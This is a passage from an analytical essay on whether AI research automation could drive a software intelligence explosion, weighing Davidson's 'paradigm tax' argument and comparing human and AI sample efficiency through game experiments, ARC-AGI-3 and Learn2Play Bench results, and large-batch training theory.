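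The second phase is a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI progress accelerates because AI systems improve AI software, with little growth in hardware. Davidson says it starts when a company's AIs, working without people, would make about as much research progress as its human researchers would without any AI developed after 2020. People and AIs working together would then achieve far more than either alone, since people could leave the execution to AIs and spend perhaps ten times as long on planning.

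For a rough calculation, he assumes that the amount of thinking put into research has grown tenfold by then. Thinking accounts for about half of what drives software progress and computation for the other half, so software would improve 10^0.5 times as fast, or about three times. AI progress as a whole would only double in speed, because part of it comes from new hardware.

In the third phase, broad deployment, AI learns thousands of particular jobs from data about real work. Each sample now takes a long time, so the number needed starts to matter. Davidson bets that the second phase will already have reduced that number to what a person needs, or less.

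The sequence works only if AI can equal human researchers before it learns as efficiently as they do. Davidson thinks it can, because AI can make up for learning less from each example by running many copies, working fast and having read far more than any person. One might object that some parts of AI research offer hardly any data, so an AI that did the whole job would have to learn as efficiently as people. Davidson answers that in practice people would keep doing those parts. Without people, AIs would have to rely on constant checking and very long deliberation. That would be a serious handicap, but he thinks their other advantages would compensate for it.

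### The paradigm tax

An AI that reaches human level in this way gets much of its skill from material that people produced, including millions of posts about current methods, billions of lines of code and a large stock of exercises built from real software. That material goes out of date once the AI starts inventing its own methods, because nobody has written about them yet. The AI may therefore match people on the techniques it learned from them but fall below them on the ones it invents. Davidson calls this disadvantage the "paradigm tax".

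Davidson thinks that having the AI write up each discovery and adding the write-up to the next model's training data would help less than one might expect. Today's models learned to understand the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, from a vast number of tutorials, answered questions and programs that use it in different settings, not from the paper that introduced it. To teach a new technique equally well, AIs would have to generate a similarly varied body of examples, and with current methods models often learn less from such material than from human writing.

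Companies could instead avoid techniques that take AIs too much data to learn, but giving up promising ideas would also slow progress. Davidson expects them to find ways to handle the tax, for example with better generated data or with learning methods that need less data. Once a model can master a new technique from a few papers, the tax disappears. AIs might then learn new techniques much better than people do, because thousands of copies could practise at once, while no person would have years of experience with a technique that had just been invented.

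Byrnes doubts that models can improve by teaching themselves. In the discussion under *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), a commenter imagined a million copies of a model each gathering a week of experience, which would then be used to train its successor. Byrnes replied that the model would train on its own mistakes and make further mistakes as a result, so it would get worse in the long run. Another commenter thought this danger came from training on unchecked output, and that experiments and human review could keep the material sound. Such checks suit AI research because it is easy to test whether a change speeds up training. It is harder to check an explanation of why the change works, or a judgement about what to try next, and these are a large part of what textbooks teach.

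One reader of Forethought's newsletter went further and suspected that an accelerating explosion might be difficult or impossible before AI learns about as efficiently as people. Research taste has to keep up with a changing field, which requires learning a lot from each new result. If this is right, AIs would need the efficient method to sustain the research that is supposed to produce it. Davidson's case is less vulnerable to this objection if the efficient method takes only a few inventions, because AIs could then reach it while most of what they know is still useful.

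Davidson expects the quality of training examples to cause a second slowdown. Companies now improve quality by drawing on human knowledge. OpenAI, for instance, has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from. To go beyond the level of the best experts, AIs would have to construct better examples than any that exist. One way is to let a model think for a long time about a problem and then train it to reach the same answer quickly. AlphaZero's network was trained in much the same way to predict the results of its search, although the rules of chess determined who had won. Davidson thinks the slowdown may be small, since data in many areas is already close to expert level and progress may not have slowed there.

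### Why a constant handicap would not stop an acceleration

Davidson expects these two shortages to slow progress but not stop it from accelerating, because they lengthen each step by about the same proportion. In his example, AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With the shortages, these steps take six months and one and a half months, so the second still takes a quarter as long as the first.

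A longer series, also invented, shows more clearly what this reasoning depends on. Suppose progress goes through four stages, each of which would normally take half as long as the one before.

| Months taken by | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No handicap | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Every stage takes 1.5 times as long | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 22.5 |
| Handicap starts at 1.5 and grows by half each stage | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 32.8 |
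| Handicap starts at 1.5 and doubles each stage | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 |
| Handicap starts at 1.5 and triples each stage | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40.5 | 97.5 |

With a constant handicap, the whole series takes seven and a half months longer, but each stage still takes half as long as the last. If the handicap grows by half at each stage, progress still accelerates, but each stage takes three-quarters as long as the last. If the handicap doubles, every stage takes the same time, and if it triples, each stage takes longer than the last. In general, if each stage would take q times as long as the one before without the handicap, and the handicap multiplies by g from stage to stage, progress accelerates only if g × q is below 1.

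The handicap might instead be a fixed time rather than a percentage. If every stage includes a month of training that nobody can shorten, the stages take 9, 5, 3 and 2 months. They keep getting shorter but can never take less than a month. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) names two major obstacles to an explosion: the months it can take to train each new generation and the limited computing power for experiments.

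Davidson assumes that the handicap stays constant because every new paradigm arrives without a body of human writing about it. But the first techniques that AIs invent will probably resemble ones that people have written about, and later ones may resemble nothing in the human record, so the handicap could grow for a while. It could also shrink as AIs learn to cope with it. Davidson also considers that improving data quality might get gradually harder up to expert level and then stop getting harder. Passing that level would then help progress accelerate, though he thinks a one-time slowdown is more likely.

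The argument also takes for granted that the stages would get shorter without any handicap. In many models of an intelligence explosion, this depends on a number called r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of the inputs to AI research

If efficiency doubles twice in the time it takes research inputs to double once, r is 2. When r is above 1, better AI researchers improve the software faster than further improvements get harder to find, so progress accelerates. When r is below 1, progress fizzles out. A constant handicap doesn't change r, but one that keeps growing has the same effect as a lower r.

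Eth and Davidson concluded that software was probably improving fast enough for an intelligence explosion. However, their evidence comes from years when hardware was also growing rapidly, and some techniques help mainly in very large training runs. Davidson illustrates this with invented figures in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). A technique might make a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but make a run with 100,000 times more computation four times as efficient. If companies could not enlarge their runs, they would never get most of that benefit.

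In his September article, Davidson thought this effect might halve r and could very plausibly prevent an explosion, though he counted it as a shortage of computation, not data. By the later post, he thought it was probably small, because companies likely measure their progress every few months, before their hardware has grown much. He was guessing at how they measure it, and he asked them to publish the figures that would settle the matter.

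Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, is much more doubtful about the acceleration itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If he is right, a constant handicap would only lengthen a process that was already slowing down.

### Whether a learning method carries over to other work

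If AIs do find a method that learns from few examples, they will have developed it mostly on programming, mathematics and simulated tasks, but Davidson's argument requires it to work in hospitals and factories too. Critics point out that language models generalise poorly beyond what they have practised. Davidson replies that this confuses a trained network with the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the same method can learn Go from scratch. Likewise, a physicist can't practise medicine, but could have learned it instead of physics with the same brain.

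He gives three examples. AlphaZero mastered several board games with one algorithm. The Transformer was designed for text but also works for images, sound and robot control. The human brain evolved on the savannah, for hunting as he puts it, but can also do string theory.

Davidson's argument depends on the method remaining efficient in a new field, and of these three examples only the brain is a clear case of that. AlphaZero carried over from chess to Go, but it still needed about five million games to overtake its opponent at Go. It also depended on features that the games share, such as fixed rules and a clear winner. The Transformer's success with images and sound shows that it can learn many kinds of material, but not that it can learn them from little data.

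The brain is also a single case, and people bring a strong prior to new tasks, including expectations about objects and other people. A learner developed on software might acquire a prior that suits software but helps little in a kitchen. Still, the brain's range is impressive, and AI companies, unlike evolution, could aim for transfer deliberately. Davidson suggests that they develop a method on coding and mathematics, then test it on very different digital tasks, such as the online game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and awkward government computer systems. They would also try a few real-world tasks, discard methods that failed to transfer and start again.

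Reed doubts that AIs could judge a learning method without real problems to test it on. This objection is stronger against an isolated laboratory than against the one Davidson describes, which has some real tasks and a good deal of information about others. The digital tests could still be misleading, because they would probably have features that ordinary work lacks, such as the ability to restart a task and, often, immediate results. A method might carry over perfectly between such tasks and still fail where results take months and customers react to what the learner does.

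Real trials would show whether a new learning method works, and they would need far fewer examples than learning every job. If a method is supposed to master a job in a month, trying it on a few dozen different jobs for a month is a fair test. But each redesign has to wait for the results of the previous trial, so ten rounds would take ten months, however many copies of the learner ran in each.

Reed also questions whether AIs would invent such a method at all. He told Transformer that even a very good automated researcher would probably do less well at coming up with new paradigms. Davidson answers in the same article that people prove efficient learning is possible, since a teenager can learn to drive with something like 20 hours of practice. That shows an efficient method exists, but not how long AIs would take to find one.

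### How sure Davidson is

Davidson would be surprised if data shortages made the software explosion take more than twice as long. He expects that after the explosion, AI will learn real work about as efficiently as people do, or better. He thinks that with worldwide cooperation, companies could record enough human work within months, though many firms may refuse to share it. Where firms compete, he guesses that AI will be able to do most of the work within a year after the explosion.

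He is less sure how AI will become so efficient. One possible route is better methods of training a network from scratch, and an explosion that fitted many years of progress into one would allow many attempts. But he admits it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has improved so far, and he does not know whether this route will reach the human level.

Davidson has more hope for *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task from material in its current input without any change to its weights. This already needs far fewer examples than training does, but it is less flexible and less lasting than human learning. He expects it would have to work with internal "thoughts" that aren't words, and it may need a change in design as large as the Transformer was. Models could also learn from data they generate themselves, or a wide search could find an entirely new approach.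 He expects some combination of these to succeed.

Patel shares the doubt about past progress and, like Reed, attributes most of that progress to better data. He cites a finding by the research group Epoch that models anyone can download are only about four months behind the best private ones. He reasons that rivals could not catch up so quickly if training methods mattered most, because they can collect a private model's answers and train on them but can't see the methods used to train it. This evidence is indirect, since methods can also spread when researchers publish or change jobs.

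If Patel is right, there is little past progress in sample efficiency to extrapolate. Davidson himself accepts that much of what forecasters count as better algorithms may be better data. A tenfold reduction in computation also does not necessarily mean that a model learns more from each example. The efficient learner would then have to come from a breakthrough. AIs might well make one, but growth in their general research output is a poor guide to when they will.

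Byrnes also expects a breakthrough, but he thinks people will probably make it, with language models as useful tools. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that the brain runs a fairly simple, undiscovered learning algorithm, and that an AI built on it would improve rapidly, with between zero and 30 person-years of further research. He compares it to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far beyond it. He guesses that a single consumer graphics chip could train such an AI to human level, and that with parallel computing the training would take a couple of weeks. Takeoff would then be abrupt even if the AI did nothing to improve itself, and it could begin before AI had automated its own research. These figures rest largely on his view of how much computation the brain performs, and nobody can check them because nobody has found the algorithm.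 His scenario also reverses Davidson's order, because the efficient learner comes first and its low computing needs make it fast.

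## How large the gap per example is between humans and AI

Patel, Byrnes and Davidson disagree about how AI will come to learn as efficiently as people, but all three think people are well ahead now. How much a better learning method would save depends on how far ahead people are. Estimates of the gap range from a millionfold to none, mainly because it is unclear what counts as an example and how much of a learner's past to include.

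### Words heard and words read

Patel starts with language, assuming that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood. (A token is the unit of text a language model reads, somewhat shorter than a word on average.) Frontier models, the most capable of their time, train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel calls this close to a millionfold difference.

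Patel's own figures support a wider range. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times 200 million, and a ratio of a million would require 200 trillion tokens. Meta reports training Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or 75,000 times the human amount, and Alibaba reports training Qwen 3 on 36 trillion, or 180,000 times. The human amount is also uncertain. At 2,000 words an hour, a child would encounter nearly 12 million words a year, but recordings of children under four suggest that they hear only a few million a year from adults. If older children also hear less than Patel assumes, the ratio is a few times larger.

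These ratios measure sample efficiency only approximately, because the two learners end up at different levels of ability. A frontier model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about tax law and organic chemistry, which very few eighteen-year-olds can do. The ratios do not show how many tokens a model would need just to match an eighteen-year-old.

The ratio has also grown at least thirtyfold since 2020, when GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, 1,500 times the human amount. Models became far more capable over the same period, so developers probably added text because they had it and it helped, not because models had become worse at learning. The ratio therefore reflects how much text companies chose to use, which may be far more than any particular skill requires.

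### Evolution as earlier training

A common objection is that people do not start from nothing. The brain evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so a newborn may resemble a model that has already been through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.

Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the equivalent of a model's weights. He puts it at three gigabytes, of which one or two per cent codes for proteins, while a frontier model takes up terabytes. The genome is actually about 750 megabytes, because it has about three billion letters of four kinds, and each letter needs two bits. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between its cells, so a list of their strengths would not fit in that space. Patel concludes that people must learn the equivalent of the weights during their lives. He thinks evolution more probably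 supplied the settings of the learning process and its loss functions, the quantities that learning is meant to reduce, such as *l* in AlphaZero's training.

This is a good argument against inherited detailed knowledge but a much weaker one against inherited priors, because a prior can be short and still save a lot of learning. For example, a tendency to look first at whatever stands out from its background would take up very little of the genome, but it could spare a child many useless experiments.

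The objection helps to explain the gap but does not make it smaller for anyone training an AI. If people learn quickly because evolution gave them a good starting point, AI developers have to find an equivalent or make up for its absence with data.

### What the senses supply

Counting only words leaves out what children see, hear and touch. In lecture slides from 2024, the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated how much visual data a child receives by age four. He assumed that two million optic nerve fibres each carry ten bytes a second and that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, which gives about 1.15 petabytes. A text collection of ten trillion tokens, at two bytes each, takes up 20 terabytes, so the child has received over fifty times as much data as a model trained on that text.

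LeCun's figure for the fibres is probably too high. Measurements on the retinas of guinea pigs suggest about ten bits a second for each fibre, where LeCun assumed ten bytes, or eighty bits. Each eye has about a million fibres, but the two eyes see nearly the same scene, so the second eye might add only a fifth to what the first one sends. Text collections have also grown, to as much as 40 trillion tokens. A new estimate for a twelve-year-old, who has been awake for about 200 million seconds, then looks like this:

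1,000,000 fibres × 10 bits × 1.2 = 12 million bits a second

12 million × 200 million seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits of vision

40 trillion tokens × 4 bits = 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits of text

By this estimate, the child has received about 15 times as much data as the text collection contains. The estimate counts four bits per token, which is the information left in text after removing whatever a reader could have predicted. If we instead count the 16 bits used to store each token, the ratio falls to about four.

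Even four may be too high for the child, because the retina removes only some of the repetition in what it sees. A child who looks at the same wall for a minute still receives much the same picture throughout. Patel's estimate is far lower, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood across all the senses. That is between 26 and several hundred tokens per waking second, whereas the retina's 12 million bits a second would be worth three million tokens. By Patel's estimate, a model trained on 10 to 100 trillion tokens has had very roughly 100 to 10,000 times as much data as a person, while by the retinal count the person has had more. Neither count includes the images that frontier models also train on.

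Evidence from blind people is a better test than either calculation. People who have been blind from birth are about as intelligent as anyone else, although they miss most of the data in LeCun's estimate. Deafblind people can reach normal intelligence with even less sensory data. So most of what passes through the optic nerve cannot be essential to general intelligence, and counting its bits is a poor way to count the examples people learn from.

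Patel also argues that deaf people, who rely on signing and reading, take in far less language than his figure of 200 million tokens. That is plausible for a deaf person among people who do not sign, but a signing family can presumably provide as much language as a speaking one. None of this shows that people could learn from words alone. A blind child still handles objects, moves around and finds out what happens when she drops a cup. A few thousand such trials might teach her more than a million hours of video, and counting bits or tokens would not capture the difference.

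### How much familiar cues are worth

Experiments with video games can separate what people learn during a task from what they already know. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) used a small game in which the player climbs ladders and avoids enemies to reach a princess. Forty people given no instructions finished it in just under a minute on average, with about 3,000 actions. The researchers then changed only the pictures, so that nothing looked like a ladder, an enemy or a princess. Another forty people needed two minutes and about 6,500 actions to finish this version.

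A reinforcement learning program took about four million actions on either version. It started with no knowledge of ladders, so replacing them with unfamiliar pictures didn't slow it down. The program therefore needed about 1,300 times as many actions as people on the first version and about 600 times as many on the second, although only the pictures had changed.

For the main experiment, Dubey and colleagues built a larger game, in which the player has to fetch a key and open a door. They hid a different kind of cue in each version and gave each version to a new group of 120 people.

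| What the new version changed | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Distinct game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original game) | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects are plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
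| As with empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks hidden among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All cues about objects hidden together | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Knowing that keys open doors helped players, but very general expectations helped more. Players lost the most time when they could no longer tell which things were objects, or assume that things that look alike behave alike. With all these cues hidden, they moved around almost at random. Many gave up, even after the researchers more than doubled the pay, so the average of 20 minutes may understate how hard the game was.

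Hiding the cues in the larger game made people about eleven times slower. That game was too hard for the program, so there is no direct comparison with a machine. If people had slowed down by the same factor in the small game, they would have needed about 33,000 actions. The program needed four million, about 120 times as many. By this rough estimate, visual priors account for a factor of about ten in a gap of over a thousand. Some of the remaining gap also comes from prior knowledge, because even in the hardest version people could rely on things falling down and the left arrow key moving them left.

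### A program with the concepts built in

Another way to test the importance of priors is to give them to a machine. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) compared 300 people with several programs on 90 simple Atari-style games. Two of the programs, DDQN and Rainbow, were standard reinforcement learning systems built on neural networks. The researchers' own program, EMPA, starts with concepts such as objects, agents, contact and goals.

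EMPA works in a cycle. It keeps a set of possible rules for the game and judges them by how well they explain what has happened so far. It then looks for events that would help it learn the rules, such as touching a kind of object it has not touched before, and plans a route to bring them about. Once it has a good guess at how to win, it uses the rules as a simulator to search for a winning sequence of moves.

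To score each learner, Tsividis and colleagues used

κ = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

In *Bait*, for example, the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key. EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps, about as fast as the median person, so its κ was at least 1 × 5/1,000, or 0.005. DDQN needed 250,000 steps to finish two levels and did not finish a third level within a million steps. If we count only the steps up to its last success, its κ was 0.4 × 2/250,000, about 1,600 times lower.

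Across the 90 games, DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67, more than 1,000 times on 45 and more than 10,000 times on 22. Rainbow did no better on average. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 games.

DDQN and Rainbow do poorly partly because their developers never tried to make them learn in a few hundred steps. People usually finish these games within 1,000 actions, and at that point both programs are still pressing buttons at random to gather experience.

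EMPA's success also has to be discounted. It receives a description of the objects and their positions, so it doesn't have to interpret images. It also expresses its guesses about the rules in the same language the games' designers used to write them. That language allows over 10³⁷ possibilities for games with ten kinds of object, but the right answer is always among them, which isn't guaranteed in a real setting such as a restaurant.

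Besides its priors, much of EMPA's advantage came from choosing which experience to collect. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced its purposeful exploration with mostly random moves, it failed badly on games that require a long series of steps before anything useful happens. People also choose their experience all the time, but a language model in pretraining can't choose what it reads next.

### StarCraft as a harder case

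The gap seems much larger for AlphaStar, with 18 years of human games and 13,300 years of self-play, though both figures are approximate. The first is based on the 971,000 human games DeepMind reported, which last about ten minutes each. The second is an estimate from outside DeepMind. It assumes 12 players trained for 44 days, each receiving about 25,000 new steps of experience a second, with about 0.37 seconds of game time in each step.

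This experience was divided among 12 players, so each had about 1,100 years. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, which very few people ever do, so the usual comparison with a person who becomes competitive in under a year overstates the gap. If a gifted person could reach Grandmaster by playing eight hours a day for five years, or about 1.7 years of continuous play, AlphaStar needed roughly 650 times as much experience per player, or 8,000 times as much if all 12 count. AlphaStar also had the help of all those human games, while the person already knew what armies, maps and scouts were before starting.

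### The cost of the next skill

In most of the comparisons so far, the AI system started with little or no relevant knowledge, while the people had years of it. A developer training a first model has to supply all the examples it needs to learn from that starting point, but someone who already has a trained model wants to know how many examples it needs to learn one more skill.

Patel thinks that AI also needs far more examples than humans do to learn a new skill after pretraining. He argues that even a pretrained model needs the equivalent of a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, while an educated person does not. He adds that a student works through a textbook problem only once or twice, fewer times than reinforcement learning requires.

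These figures describe training that changes the model's weights. In-context learning needs far fewer examples. A model can often continue in an unfamiliar notation after seeing one example, and can often use new software correctly after reading the manual once. People do about as well with the same material. It is unclear whether models can do this only when the new thing closely resembles something in their training data. Two recent tests address this by having models and people learn games that neither has seen before.

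### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

The first test comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. A player has at most a handful of keys and can also select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both.

A level's score depends on how many actions the AI takes, *a*, compared with a human baseline, *h*:

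score = (h / a)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the AI can reason for as long as it likes between them at no cost to its score. In an earlier report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation equated efficiency in actions with efficiency in learning and hoped that the new test would allow the first formal comparison between people and AI.

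This measure is close to a pure count of samples, since it ignores time and computation. However, low scores are hard to interpret. At the launch in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5 per cent. The foundation stops a run once the AI has used five times the human number of actions on a level, and a model that finished every level just within that limit would score about 4 per cent. The early models must therefore have left most levels unfinished. They were failing to work out the games, so their scores can't be used to estimate how many more actions they would have needed.

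Six months later, OpenAI's model Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one harness and 99.9 per cent in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that passes information between a model and its task. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

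OpenAI had already shown why this matters with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew long, so Sol kept having to work out the game again. Retaining the reasoning and summarising the old moves raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports a similar effect in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which went from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

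The two scores therefore suit different comparisons. To show progress between models, TNW compares Astra's 62.7 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that Sol scored in the Standard harness. Astra's score could mean, for example, that it finished every level with about a quarter more actions than people, or that it matched people on most levels and failed the rest. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because people do not forget their reasoning after every move. With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average.

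So the gap per example has closed or even reversed in these games. Before the launch, ARC Prize thought that AI might solve the games but would need far more exploration than people. It now finds that once a frontier model understands a game, the model usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

The human baseline is a reasonable but not extreme standard. The testers were about 500 members of the public, and the baseline is the median among those who finished a level. The claim that people can solve every game means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game solved it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

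Astra also used a lot of computation for each action. Its 99.9 per cent run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, even though it took few actions. The foundation paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus bonuses. Neither sum directly measures the effort of thinking.

### Whether the games measure learning or earlier practice

*ARC-AGI-3* is designed to avoid testing prior knowledge. Its games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures such as keys, and they require only a basic understanding of objects, shapes, simple physics and agents. In the terms of Dubey and colleagues' experiment, the games hide what things mean but leave them visible as objects. Its designers also checked whether one short program could solve two different games, which would suggest that the games were too similar.

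But a developer could still train a model on a huge number of similar games. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier tests, intentionally or not. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, for instance, used the right code for the colours in those puzzles without being told it. To make such training harder, the foundation keeps the scored games private and designed them to differ from the public ones.

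If OpenAI did train Astra on many similar games, its low action counts in new games depend on a great deal of earlier practice, as do those of a tester who grew up playing video games. The result is therefore good evidence about how many examples a new skill takes when it resembles earlier ones, but weaker evidence that Astra could learn something quite unlike its training from equally few. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

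### Rules that contradict common sense

The second test is designed to make prior knowledge useless or even harmful. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games with hidden rules, some deliberately absurd. In one, an employee gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch and gains nothing by working hard. Players attempt each game five times, or ten if it is especially hard, and can use what they learned in earlier attempts. The models' weights stay fixed, so any improvement they make must come from their record of those attempts.

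The researchers also had 21 to 30 college students play each game. Scores are percentages of a reference score, which for most games is the best possible result.

| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt | Gain from early to late attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
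| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 with a plain record of past attempts | 60.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 with no memory of past attempts | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Average of all students | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |

(Claude Code and OpenCode are harnesses that let a model write notes and run programs.)

Li and colleagues emphasise that the top students scored higher than any AI system. The top students' 84.3 is a combined score from different people, because the researchers looked at the results for each of the 20 games and picked the best of more than twenty students. Each model's figure is an average over three runs. The average student scored about half of 84.3, below every AI system in the study except one run with the small model GPT-5 Mini.

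The students were at some disadvantage because they could not use programs. In a game about predicting a machine's behaviour, the two best students also almost stopped testing the machine after the first few attempts, and it is unclear whether they were bored or confident. The top three students in each game explored more widely than the models, repeating less of their previous attempt. After a worse result, they set a new personal best on the next attempt in 33 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent for the models, though the human figure rests on only 39 cases.

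When Opus 5 could not remember its earlier attempts, it did not improve from one to the next, so the gains in the other runs came from experience. It still averaged 36.6, more than the average student did with memory. Much of its lead over ordinary players must therefore come from what it already knew or worked out within a single attempt. With a plain record of its past attempts, it gained 11.4 points, almost the same as the average student. Better harnesses raised that gain to 21.3 points in OpenCode and 27.1 in Claude Code.

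In this test, a frontier model learns from each attempt about as well as an ordinary person, or better. The top students had higher peak scores, but the leading models had higher average scores. The gap is far smaller than the thousandfold gaps in the older experiments.

### From a few attempts to a lasting skill

All this learning happens within one session, and a model needs a record of it to use it later, whereas a person who has learned a game still knows it next month without rereading her notes. A record of five or ten attempts at a text game fits into a model's input, but a record of a year in an office may not, in which case the model would have to condense what it has learned.

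Li and colleagues found that condensing experience into lessons can hurt performance. In a game about combining gems, one system tried combining two advanced gems once, and it failed. The system then wrote a rule against all such combinations, including ones it had never tried, and its score stopped improving. With Kimi K3, keeping the full record worked better than any of the condensing methods. With Opus 5 the results were mixed, and two of those methods reached higher best scores than the full record. Weaker models also had trouble when the characters or layouts changed but the rules stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 5 improved less than half as fast then, while Opus 5's improvement slowed only a little.

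Developers still have to change the weights when a skill does not fit into a session or has little in common with the model's earlier training, and the gap is then probably much larger. Patel's best example is robotics. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough to teach AI to do complex, open-ended work with one. Prior knowledge again explains some of that difference, since the person has been using his own arms since infancy. But developers have to supply that knowledge to the robot, and nobody has yet found a way to do that with a few hours of examples.

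## How far parallel computing can shorten learning

An AI can learn from millions of hours of recorded demonstrations quickly because thousands of chips can process them at the same time. In the formula T ≈ N × d / P, doubling P, the number of samples that run at once, halves the calendar time T. This holds only until each serial step uses enough samples, after which adding more hardly reduces the number of steps.

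### Gradients, noise and batches

A neural network learns through small changes to its weights that reduce its loss, the measure of its errors. The *gradient* lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. An update moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The training program must then compute a new gradient, because the old one was correct only for the old weights.

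The exact gradient is an average over every example the network could be given, such as every chess position that could arise in play. No program can compute that, so training programs estimate the gradient from a *batch*, a limited number of examples. AlphaZero's batches contained 4,096 positions. A single position gives a poor estimate, because a good move may come from a lost game. Such accidents create *noise* in the gradient, which mostly cancels out in a large batch. Using four times as many examples halves the typical error, as in an opinion poll.

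Chips can share a batch because each can calculate its own examples' contribution to the update without using the other examples. AlphaZero's updates ran on 64 chips, so if they split the batch of 4,096 positions evenly, each handled 64. The chips then average their results and make one update together. With twice as many chips, the batch could be twice as large and take about the same time to process.

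Doubling the batch roughly halves the number of steps if the estimate is mostly noise, because one update from the doubled batch achieves about as much as two successive updates from the original. If the estimate is already nearly exact, the update barely changes and the extra chips save almost no time.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this reasoning into a formula. For a batch of B examples, the best improvement that one update can make is

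Δ = Δmax / (1 + Bnoise / B)

Δmax is the improvement the exact gradient would give. Bnoise is the noise scale, which in its simplest form is the total variance of the gradients from single examples divided by the squared length of the true gradient. A batch equal to the noise scale gives half the maximum improvement, and a batch ten times larger gives 91 per cent.

### What speed costs in examples

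Less progress per update means more updates. Let S be the number of updates a run needs to reach a stated level and E the number of examples. Smin is the fewest updates that could suffice, with enormous batches, and Emin is the fewest examples that could suffice, with tiny ones. McCandlish and colleagues' formula relates them:

(S / Smin − 1)(E / Emin − 1) = 1

The *critical batch size*, Bcrit, is Emin / Smin. Since E is S multiplied by B, the formula can be split into two:

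S = Smin × (1 + Bcrit / B)

E = Emin × (1 + B / Bcrit)

| Batch size, as a multiple of the critical size | Updates, as a multiple of the minimum | Examples, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 101 |

At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of examples. At ten times that size, it needs only 1.1 times the minimum number of updates but 11 times the minimum number of examples. Making this tenfold increase would require ten times as many chips to keep each update equally quick, and the run would finish 45 per cent sooner. Another tenfold increase would shorten this faster run by only 8 per cent.

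A learner's sample efficiency therefore depends partly on how quickly its developer wants it to learn. Using extra examples to save time can make sense in chess, where generating them takes only computation, but it makes much less sense when each example involves a real patient or factory.

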